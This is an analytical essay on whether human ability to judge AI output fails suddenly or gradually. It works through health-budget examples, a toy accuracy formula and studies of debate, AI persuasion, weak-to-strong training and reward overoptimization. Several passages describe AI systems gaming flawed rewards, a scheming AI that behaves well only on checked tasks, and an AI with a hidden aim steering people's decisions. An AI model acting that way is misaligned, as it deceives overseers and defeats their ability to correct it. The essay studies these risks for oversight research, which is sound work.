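# Sharp versus gradual limits to human evaluation of AI: consequences for strategy

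## What does it mean to reach the limit of human evaluation?

Human evaluation of AI means people judging what an AI system has produced, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, a programmer reviews generated code, or an editor checks a translation. Developers depend on it during training, because people's ratings shape what a system learns to do, and users depend on it when they decide whether to act on an answer. It works only while people can tell better answers from worse ones, which becomes harder as AI systems grow more capable. People may lose this ability gradually, over a wide range of AI capability, or nearly all at once, over a narrow range. The two possibilities call for different precautions. The loss is hardest to deal with when a choice depends on values, because no outside test can then replace human judgement.

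A health budget is a choice of this kind. In the early 1990s, Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, to every resident below the federal poverty line, and to pay for this by covering only a basic list of treatments. According to *Priority setting in health care*, a review of eight countries, officials held eleven public hearings and 47 town meetings, ran a telephone survey, and used the answers to build a scale of well-being, with which they ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. Public outcry over the ranking made them give up the method. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, an article on the British agency that appraises treatments, attributes the trouble to ranking by cost-effectiveness alone, which had put efficient interventions above potentially life-saving ones such as appendectomies.

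Health economists often count benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. *Harnessing health economic evaluation for policy and practice* points out that funding treatments with the lowest cost per QALY first tends to favour people who are cheaper or simpler to treat. Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom therefore accept a higher price for the same gain in health when the illness is more severe, according to *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare*. Facts or measurements alone cannot settle how much higher the price should be, because the answer depends on what people value, and this makes the budget a value-laden choice.

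Suppose that an AI system now draws up the plan. If the plan is two pages long, a committee can read the list, notice that appendectomies rank too low, and object, as the people of Oregon did. If it is two thousand pages long and includes a formula that scores every patient, the committee could miss the same sort of error in a single line. Software from the company Optum, which hospitals across the United States used to manage the care of more than 200 million patients, contained such an error. It used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate the patient's need, and so gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* describes the 2019 study that exposed the fault. The input data did not include race, so a reviewer who checked the inputs for race would not have found the fault.

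In the Optum case, experts who looked in the right place could see the fault. But suppose the plan rests on an unfamiliar theory of how the costs of illness are spread over a lifetime, and on a moral argument for weighing those costs that no ethicist has made. The committee might read every sentence and still be unable to tell a sound plan from a subtly bad one.

Current models already have tendencies that someone reading a single recommendation would miss. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 208 short cases from rare-disease care, each with two medically defensible options that served different ethical principles. The models overwhelmingly favoured sharing resources equally over allocating them by need. They also leaned towards justice when a committee was to decide, and towards the patient's benefit or wishes when a clinician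 or the patient was to decide. In a kidney transplant experiment reported in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models largely agreed with people that patients who harm their own health bear some responsibility for it. Yet most people gave the organ to the less culpable patient, while the models defaulted to a random draw. These results don't prove the models wrong. A lottery for kidneys has respectable defenders, and Zhao and colleagues stress that they measured patterns of choice, not correctness. Each answer was defensible on its own, and the pattern became visible only across many cases.

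### Overseers, gaps and the meaning of "better"

An overseer is a person, a team, or an already trusted AI system that judges another AI system's output. Evaluation is the overseer's attempt to tell better output from worse. The capability gap is how far the AI's ability at a task exceeds the overseer's. It varies with the task and the overseer, so a clinician and a layperson who read the same medical advice face different gaps. The evaluation limit is the range of AI capability in which the overseer's accuracy at telling better choices from worse ones falls towards that of random guessing.

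According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), people misjudge answers because they have biases, because they lack knowledge of the subject, and because some questions take more reasoning than they can do in the time available. An AI system can exploit these weaknesses without any intention to deceive. If it learns from human ratings, it learns which answers people rate highly, and some of those answers sound right but are wrong.

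Calling an answer to a value-laden question "wrong" presupposes a standard. The same article suggests using the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in noticing their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can carry out the procedure, different people might reach different answers, and the article leaves open whether the idea is well defined for real human beings. Still, a modest version of it took place in Oregon, where the list changed after people saw what their stated preferences implied and thought again. An overseer's accuracy on value-laden choices can then be defined as agreement with the verdict that much longer reflection would reach, though it is undefined where reflection would reach no verdict.

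Researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods that help overseers judge output they could not judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used the term for cases where the true standard exists but takes too long to apply to every training example. In its example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection. They don't have time for that, so they reward something quicker to check, such as the absence of visible dirt, and the robot can earn that reward by hiding the mess under the rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) applied the term to the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where more hours of inspection may not help at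 all.

Many of the proposed methods break a large judgement into small ones. In a 2018 talk, Amanda Askell gave the example of a large set of industrial robots. She could not say whether the robots were doing a good job overall, but a person can check whether one small movement by one robot will have a particular small result. It is less clear whether a value-laden plan can be divided this way. For example, a committee can approve every line of a health budget and still object to the budget as a whole.

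### Judging the plan and judging the planner

An overseer who cannot follow a plan may still learn something about it from how it was produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating the process that produced it, which includes the AI system and the way its developers built it. In practice, most evaluation mixes the two. Patients rely on process evaluation when they trust a surgeon because of her training and record, though they could not follow the operation. Similarly, overseers can study an AI system's behaviour on tasks whose answers they can check, or examine its internal workings, and infer how it will behave on tasks whose answers they cannot check.

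How far output evaluation reaches depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith sorts research into work that tries to raise a clear number, work that resembles normal science or mathematics, and conceptual work, such as philosophy, where people have little to go on besides their own thinking. A health plan contains all three. The department can check a forecast of hospital admissions against next year's admissions, but it has no such check for the weight the plan gives to severity. AI assistants can help overseers evaluate work they otherwise couldn't, but Carlsmith doubts they could enable average online gig workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

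Process evaluation has a different weakness, which is that it relies on tasks people can check to predict how a system will do on tasks they can't. A scheming AI, one that hides its aims and behaves well to gain power later, would do well on every task it expected people to check. Even without scheming, the inference may be weak. Years of accurate admissions forecasts are little evidence of how a system would weigh a child's treatment against a pensioner's. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds the same difficulty in political theory. On one well-known account, people can accept an authority whose reasoning they don't understand if its record is good, but this works only while they can still judge the record for themselves.

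(Machine-learning researchers also speak of "process supervision" when they mark each step of a written solution and not just the final answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence that this can work better in mathematics. The written steps are still output, though, and someone has to be able to judge them.)

### Too much to read, or impossible to understand

A committee can fail to evaluate a plan because it has no time to read it, or because it reads the plan and cannot follow it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, noting that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that some AI behaviour is inherently too complex to evaluate easily. Either difficulty can occur without the other. Someone who can understand any single pharmacy receipt still cannot read ten million of them, and someone with the whole day free may be unable to follow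 a one-page proof.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work beyond expert understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and in leading open-source AI projects Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Comment counts are only indirect evidence, since a careful reader may have nothing to remark on, and Selsam speaks for only one laboratory. Still, both suggest that people have stopped reading code they could probably understand.

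The remedies differ too. More readers or random samples help when there is too much to read, but no amount of sampling helps with something that nobody can explain. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a selected piece of AI research explain it without AI assistance, and work on it stops if they cannot. The audits do not require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole understands, and a sampling scheme could hardly require more.

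Long plans combine the two difficulties. A person who approves the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps) has to assess each decision as an expert would, follow the plan, consult scattered sources and remember what the agent has already done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as a load on working memory that current interfaces do not support. Each step may be readable even when the whole plan is too large to hold in mind. People also do not always know whether they have reached their limit. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) acknowledges that a well-built argument can make readers feel they understand before they do.

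### Why small errors might cost a great deal

Value fragility is the thesis that leaving out or distorting a small part of human values can destroy most of an outcome's worth. The argument is that a powerful optimiser, which searches for whatever scores highest on a stated goal, will sacrifice anything the goal omits if doing so gains even a little more of what the goal includes. If a goal covers happiness and discovery but leaves out people's dislike of repetition, the highest-scoring future might be one splendid day lived over and over. Similarly, a health plan that maximises only years of healthy life would close the hospices, because care for the dying adds almost no such years. A less thorough planner might only cut back the hospices, rather than find every saving of this kind in the system.

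The main objection is that the thesis depends on extreme optimisation, and that without it small differences in values may have only small effects. Within ordinary bounds, a system with slightly odd notions of helpfulness and honesty may do nearly what a properly helpful and honest system would do. Some goals also need few resources, or include a concern for what others want, and these give a system much less reason to push anything to an extreme. The Optum case is compatible with this milder view, since one bad proxy harmed many patients without making hospital care worthless. The dispute is unresolved, and it affects how much harm an overseer's mistakes can do. Missing a few small distortions does little damage on the milder view, but if value is fragile, overlooking one omission from an otherwise excellent plan can mean losing nearly everything of value, and such an omission is about the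 hardest kind of error to see.

### Two pictures and one formula

On the threshold picture, the overseer's ability fails over a narrow range of AI capability. On the gradient picture it declines over a wide range, and at different rates in different domains. One formula can express both. Suppose that an overseer repeatedly compares two plans, of which one is better, and let p be the share of comparisons the overseer gets right:

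p(g) = 1/2 + (1/2) / (1 + exp((g − 5) / w))

The capability gap is g, in arbitrary units, and w is the width of the decline. The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has fitted it to data, and the midpoint of 5 is a free choice. Accuracy is close to 100% when the gap is far below 5, because the exponential term is close to zero, and falls towards 50%, the same as guessing, as the gap rises far above 5 and the term becomes very large. At a gap of 5, accuracy is 75% whatever the width.

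| Capability gap | Accuracy with w = 2 | Accuracy with w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 81% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 6 | 69% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 59% | 50% |

As the gap grows from 4 to 6, the overseer with w = 2 falls from 81% to 69%, continuing a decline that anyone tracking the results could notice. The overseer with w = 0.2 falls from 99.7% to 50.3%, and just before failing it looks nearly perfect and much better than the first overseer. A good record at a gap of 4 is therefore weak evidence of performance at a gap of 6 unless the width w is already known. In general, the fall from 95% to 55% takes about 4.4 times w, which is almost nine units of capability when w = 2 and less than one when w = 0.2.

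*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses a model similar to this toy one. It treats oversight as a game between unequal players and gives each an Elo score, as in chess, where the difference between two players' scores predicts who wins. A player's score at a given oversight task is flat while the player is incompetent, then rises linearly with general capability, then flattens again when further capability no longer helps. The steeper the rise, the narrower the range of general capability over which the overseer starts to lose.

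The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it never lets accuracy fall below 50%, but an AI system that has learned to win approval could lead an overseer to prefer the worse plan more often than not. Second, it describes only one kind of question at a time. If ten domains each have the narrow width of 0.2, with midpoints at gaps of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, average accuracy falls from 82.5% at a gap of 4 to 72.5% at a gap of 6. This is much like the gentle curve, although accuracy in each domain drops abruptly. So a smooth average does not rule out sharp thresholds in individual domains. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes a similar point about debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. It suggests that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it, but cautions that the region in between could be very large or that the threshold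 could differ widely from question to question.

Rost gives a reason to worry that different checks might fail at the same time. Voters, courts and legislatures check an expert body in different ways, and while the body is only somewhat more capable than they are, one check can work when another fails. But every check depends on someone being able to understand what the body is doing. Rost argues that if the gap in capability becomes radical, the checks begin to degrade together. This is an argument from political theory about a system that does not yet exist, so we need experiments to find out which curve real judges follow.

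### Three meanings of "sharp"

People who say that evaluation will fail sharply may mean any of three things, each of which can happen without the others. A failure is sharp in capability if it happens over a narrow range of the gap (a small w). It is sharp in calendar time if it takes only weeks or months for overseers to lose their ability to evaluate. It is sharp in consequences if a small loss of accuracy causes a large loss of value.

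If an overseer with w = 0.2 chooses between AI-written menus for hospital canteens, and the gap grows by a tenth of a unit a year, accuracy takes nearly nine years to fall from 95% to 55%. The fall is still abrupt when measured against the capability gap, as the table shows, but it happens slowly, and the harm from a bad choice is only a dull lunch.

Even if overseers' accuracy declines gradually as the gap widens, it can fall suddenly when the gap widens quickly. Suppose that a health department's overseers have w = 2, and that one software upgrade raises the gap from 1 to 9. Their accuracy falls from 94% to 56% overnight. The damage stays small if each plan runs in only one district and lapses after a month. Something like this may already have happened with the volume of code. Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, as recalling that people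 still read the code one or one and a half model generations ago. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that people quickly stopped reading the code, with no sign that it had become incomprehensible.

A limit can be sharp in its consequences alone. For example, a plan might have 500 linked choices and be worthless unless the overseer gets every one right. If errors are independent, an overseer with 99.9% accuracy on each choice gets all 500 right about 61% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy does so only 0.7% of the time. With w = 2 and a gap that grows by half a unit a year, accuracy takes about nine years to fall from 99.9% to 99%, and the overseer is still more capable than the AI throughout that period.

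## Does human judgement of AI fail suddenly or by degrees?

An experiment that settled this question would have the same overseers judge the work of a series of AI systems, each slightly more capable than the last, on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Plotting the overseers' accuracy against the capability gap would show how suddenly or gradually their judgement fails. None of the experiments below does all of this. Most compare a few widely spaced levels of capability, and several use AI judges instead of people. They do show some causes of failed judgement, and they help explain why the same decline can look smooth on one measure and abrupt on another.

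### Experiments from 2026

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how much debate helps a judge that is less capable than the debaters. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model then acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the argument in favour. The researchers used software tests and hidden answer grids to determine which solutions were correct. The judge's score averaged how well it identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones, so approving everything would not earn a high score.

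| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |
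| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |

A critic's help may not fade steadily as judges fall further behind. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, solving one puzzle in eight on its own while its critic solved five in eight, yet it gained 14 points. The smaller gpt-oss model was only about nine points behind its critic and gained almost nothing. This comparison is only suggestive because it mixes two kinds of task. Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

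Neither condition held in the two pairs that failed. In a sample of transcripts where the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict, it did its own checking in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly just summarised the objection. This is a large, abrupt change in how the judge works, without any change in capability. However, five pairs are too few to tell a sudden failure from a gradual one, and Elasky and colleagues concede that they cannot cleanly separate their conditions from general capability.

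People can stop checking too, and the AI's speed seems to be a large part of the reason. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the conversations, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies, and the listener rated their agreement before and after on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved listeners 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the policies themselves. The researchers then slowed the AI to a debater's pace, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. Its lead over the debaters, who had since been coached, fell to zero.

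Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, influence on listeners grew gradually, rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims in a conversation. There was no obvious jump at any particular number, though thirteen averages could easily hide thresholds in individual people. Listeners were already very poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The researchers' own software checked these claims by searching the web, so they weren't beyond human understanding, but listeners had no time to look them up.

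However, someone who moves 13 points towards a good policy has made no mistake, and the experiment couldn't show which of the ten policies were good. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) used decisions that did have a better option, such as hiring the stronger of two candidates. An AI with a hidden aim achieved it in 65.4% of cases, but in only 30.4% when a weaker AI read the conversation and sent the participant private warnings. If a warning from a weaker model was often enough, most participants could probably have seen the problem once it was pointed out. The warnings also lowered the success rate of honest assistants by 8.6 percentage points. The study had only 120 participants and compared them with people who had a different AI adviser, so it doesn't show how they would have chosen alone.

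Experts do much better when they have time to read. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an AI agent with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the AI versions as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Although nobody had an automatic test for this kind of mistake, an expert noticed that one agent had tried a few statistical signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the expert called "a huge leap".

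AI reviewers had found many of the same faults, but they mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents treated them all alike, adding caveats where they should have started again. Finding a flaw and knowing how much it matters are evidently separate skills. The agents' own reviewing tool rejected every draft over some fifteen rounds, but neither paper deserved acceptance, so a tool that rejected everything would have had the same record. The human experts weren't tested on a good AI paper either, and they knew that an AI had written what they were reading.

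Kirgis and colleagues supply only one data point on the shape of the decline, and it comes from a case where the AI is still worse than its overseers. They also give a reason to doubt that accuracy starts anywhere near 100%, as it does in the toy formula. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been run again. When experts judge their peers' work this inconsistently, their accuracy has less far to fall before it is no better than guessing.

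### Earlier experiments with weaker supervisors

The worry behind these studies predates the models they tested. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method now known as sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. It uses an AI system that knows more about a subject than some people and less than others. The less knowledgeable people try to get good work out of the system without expert help, and experts then grade the result. For example, a layperson might use a medical model to answer patients' questions, and doctors would grade the answers. Because experts can check the results, researchers can study the problem of supervising a more knowledgeable system before experts face it too.

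In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer exam questions outside their expertise, and questions about long texts they had no time to read, with help from a chat assistant that was often wrong. The participants did better than both the assistant alone and people without it, but not as well as experts. This was encouraging, but it covered one small capability gap, and the method stops working when no expert knows more than the AI. Kirgis and colleagues were still able to use it in 2026 by finding people who had done months of private work on the exact question.

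Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the weak human with a weak model. They were researchers at OpenAI, and they trained models as large as GPT-4 on answers from models as small as GPT-2, errors included. Then they measured how much of the strong model's ability survived:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 84%, then the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 80%.

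The results varied widely by domain. On standard language tasks, the best method recovered nearly 80% even across the widest gap between supervisor and student. On chess puzzles, the share was above 40% when the two were close in size and near zero for the smallest supervisors. For predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, it was only about 10%, and it rarely passed 20% even when the gap was small. This fits the gradient picture's claim that domains decline at different rates. The poor results on the preference task are also discouraging for value-laden choices, because that task is the closest of the three to a value judgement.

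Still, Burns and colleagues measured what a student learns from faulty labels, not whether a supervisor can tell that the student has gone wrong. A large model may also overcome a small model's mistakes more easily than a person's. The method has since become a testing ground for research done by AI. Kirgis and colleagues survey work that includes a 2026 project in which AI agents searched for better ways to train strong models under weak supervision, and outperformed a limited human baseline. Those agents could use an automatic score to tell when they were succeeding.

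### A smooth decline and an abrupt one

In 2022, two groups studied what happens when an AI system pursues an imperfect stand-in for what people want. One found a smooth decline and the other found sudden falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate an answer. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As the optimisation went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

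In the simplest case, the system writes many answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. The change in true score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the system's answers from where they started (it is the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. Take α = 1 and β = 0.1, numbers chosen only for illustration. The true score peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5. At d = 4 and at d = 6 the gain is 2.4, so nothing dramatic happens on either side of the peak. At d = 10 the whole gain has gone, and beyond that the system is worse than when it started. Both constants changed smoothly as the reward models grew, so the researchers could forecast the curve for one size from the others.

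In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed goals in simulated worlds, including a traffic system, a pandemic and a video game. They varied how capable the agents were, for instance by enlarging their neural networks. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed goal and lower on the true one, and in some cases the true score dropped sharply at a certain level of capability. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks helped cars merge onto the motorway, but past a certain size, the network learned to hold cars on the slip road indefinitely so that the motorway traffic stayed fast.

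The two groups' results differ partly because they varied different things. Gao and colleagues mostly held the system fixed and optimised it harder in small steps. When they tried a larger language model, its true score peaked at about the same distance. Pan and colleagues trained separate agents of different sizes, and one agent could find a strategy that the next smaller one had missed.

How suddenly judgement fails also depends on the number of ways to cheat. Suppose an agent can either merge cars properly, which scores 10 on both the flawed goal and the true one, or block the slip road, which scores 12 on the flawed goal and −5 on the true one. If only agents above capability 7 can discover blocking, the true score drops from 10 to −5 at that point. A language model, by contrast, answers thousands of different questions, and a learned reward model has small errors scattered over all of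 them. As with the ten domains in the earlier example, the average score can fall gradually even if the model learns to exploit each error abruptly.

The average results of an AI system that gives everyday advice on many subjects would probably follow the smooth pattern. A single health budget based on one bad proxy seems closer to the slip-road case. Neither experiment had an overseer who could step in. A traffic engineer who saw a queue of stationary cars would change the goal, so how much an overseer helps depends on whether the failure is visible.

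### How a metric can create or hide a jump

Some jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Around 2022, several groups reported that large language models suddenly gained abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that smaller ones lacked entirely. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that the usual score for arithmetic gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they scored the same answers by closeness to the correct one, the jump became a steady improvement. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

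The earlier arithmetic for the plan of 500 linked choices also applies to an overseer. If she checks a plan of 100 steps and her mistakes are again independent, her chances of making no mistakes are as follows.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of judging all 100 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 97% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

As the plans get harder, her accuracy per step slips from 99% to 95%, while her success with whole plans drops from more than one in three to less than one in a hundred. Both columns describe the same person doing the same work, and which is the better guide depends on the consequences of a mistake. The per-step column is better if each missed flaw wastes a little money, but if one missed flaw ruins the plan, the whole-plan column matters and the collapse is real in every practical sense.

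A metric can also hide a sudden failure. Suppose an overseer reviews plans containing 100 known flaws, five of them serious, and catches 95, including all five serious ones. A more capable AI then learns to disguise the serious flaws, and she catches only the same 90 minor ones. Her score falls from 95% to 90%, though she now misses every serious flaw.

How narrow a failure appears also depends on the scale used for capability. A failure that occurs between one model and another with ten times the computing power is narrow if each tenfold increase counts as one step, and wide if one counts units of computing. Pan and colleagues measured capability partly by network size, Elasky and colleagues used the share of problems a model solved, and Hackenburg and colleagues had no single scale. Widths from different experiments therefore can't be compared, and a failure is only narrow or wide relative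 to the gap in capability between successive model releases.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps come from how results are scored, but others may have other causes. In the traffic simulation, the cars on the slip road actually stopped. A more gradual scoring rule might make the drop in the graph less steep, but the agent would still have changed its strategy.

### Choices without an answer key

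Every experiment so far that measured accuracy had some kind of answer key, whether software tests, options with known payoffs or experts who had done the work themselves. Value-laden choices, such as how much weight a health budget should give to the severity of an illness, have no answer key. Researchers who study moral advice mostly measure approval instead of accuracy.

AI systems do well by this measure. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which people often preferred AI answers to moral dilemmas over human ones, and thought them more virtuous and trustworthy. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, cite later work by Dillion and colleagues, whose participants rated AI advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than that of a moral expert. But according to the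 University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people distrust such advice, especially when it is utilitarian, meaning it favours whatever does the most good overall.

Distrusting an AI may not stop people from being swayed by it, however. Landes and colleagues gave 189 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 after another buyer offers $300. Everyone read advice written by an AI, but some were led to believe it came from a philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, yet the advice swayed them just as much when they thought it came from the AI. In a second experiment, with 490 people, some participants first saw the assistant give useless answers, such as suggesting interpretive dance to improve a group project. They rated it as far less trustworthy, but its later advice on the dilemma swayed them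 no less. This is bad news for process evaluation, since these people had seen a poor track record and didn't use it.

A high rating for moral advice could mean that the advice is better or only that it reads better. Researchers can check code by running it, but the standard for a moral question is the verdict of much longer reflection, which none of these studies measured. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest, by accident, when they questioned their listeners again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. Further thought may have undone most of the persuasion, or the listeners may simply have forgotten the arguments, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones and nobody asked these listeners to reflect in the meantime.

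In experiments with answer keys, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if the judge tests the objection, for instance by working through an input on which the program would fail. This dependence on checking probably carries over to open-ended questions, where it is a greater problem because the judge has no comparable test. A judge who hears that a budget undervalues severe illness can ask whether the objection fits her other convictions, and whether following it would lead to results she finds unacceptable, but these checks use the same judgement that is in doubt. Elasky and colleagues treat the extension to open-ended questions as a hypothesis for later work.

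The results of Kirgis and colleagues are more encouraging, because originality and significance can't be checked against known correct answers either, and their experts easily rejected the papers. But those papers were plainly bad, and machine learning experts find out fairly often whether an idea worked, which ethicists rarely do. The preference results of Burns and colleagues and the disagreement between NeurIPS committees suggest that an overseer's accuracy on questions of value and quality may start low. If so, part of the dispute over sudden versus gradual failure matters little in these domains, because accuracy that starts at 65% has little room to fall.

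### Has the limit already passed unnoticed?

Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, gives the best-known reason to think the danger lies in these domains. He argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find these questions very hard. He lists the ways things could still go well. People could solve the questions in advance and build the answers into AI, or come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning and build that in. They could also have AI learn philosophy from people, halt technology for thousands of years of reflection, or keep AI systems corrigible while those who care about philosophy work on it. He thinks each of these is likely to go wrong somewhere, given competition between developers and how easily people's values can be corrupted.

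A reader called Shmi objected that such lists mostly reveal a lack of imagination. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter, became extraordinarily precise although its mathematical foundations are still unsound, so perhaps people can make AI go well without settling every deep question. Dai replied that if a long search turns up only difficult approaches, that is some evidence that the problem is difficult. The physics example is also weaker when applied to evaluation, because physicists could trust a theory with shaky foundations as experiments kept confirming its predictions, and moral philosophy has no such experiments.

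William_S, commenting on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, raised a stronger objection, suggesting that a pretty good future might need far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this but thought it unwise to rely on it. As with value fragility, the answer depends on how much harm small mistakes do.

Dai also wants AI systems that can distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and people would need the same skill to supervise them. In an episode of its podcast, the research group Forethought discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level. If no one could, we may already have passed the limit of our ability to evaluate AI on moral questions. This could happen even if AI isn't wiser than people. Dai's own interview, Forethought's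 *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, raises the possibility that AI systems' philosophical competence will lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If a system were mediocre at ethics but excellent at persuasion, overseers could be unable to tell its better advice from its worse.

There is some evidence for this claim, but it is indirect. People rate AI moral advice highly, and they can't pick out false statements in a fast conversation. In a third experiment by Landes and colleagues, with 663 participants, a bare recommendation to sell the laptop to the higher bidder influenced people about as much as one with good reasons. None of this shows that overseers have reached the limit as defined earlier. To show that, researchers would have to give people pairs of answers, one better than the other by the standard of long reflection, and find that they chose no better than chance.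 The studies so far are compatible with overseers getting either 80% or 50% of such pairs right.

A more direct reply is that people still recognise clear moral errors. Nobody needs a theory of justice to reject a budget that abandons disabled children, and the people of Oregon saw what was wrong with their list. Landes and colleagues found some support for this in the same experiment, where a third group read a recommendation backed by absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. These participants moved about 7 points away from the advice, roughly as far as the bare recommendation had moved others towards it. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it, but it suggests that people read AI advice closely enough to notice when something is badly wrong.

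This result doesn't show that people would notice a subtle flaw, such as one bad premise in a plausible argument. The sentient laptop was a much more obvious error, and the same people were indifferent to whether the advice had any real reasons behind it. Landes and colleagues think people check only whether advice seems good enough before deferring to it. What counts as a clear error also changes over time. Many educated people once defended slavery with arguments their contemporaries found respectable.

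The reply works best when the error is visible in the answer itself. Almost anyone would have judged the bias in the Optum software to be wrong, but they couldn't see it until researchers examined what lay behind the risk scores.

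## Would people notice the limit approaching?

A health department can test whether its committee still spots bad AI-drafted budgets by planting some bad ones. Suppose it shows the committee 200 pairs of budgets, and one budget in each pair has a hidden flaw, such as a formula that leaves out hospice care. The toy accuracy formula predicts how many pairs the committee would get wrong if its ability declines over a wide range (w = 2) or a narrow one (w = 0.2).

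| Capability gap | Expected mistakes in 200 with w = 2 | Expected mistakes in 200 with w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | fewer than 1 |
| 6 | 62 | 99 |

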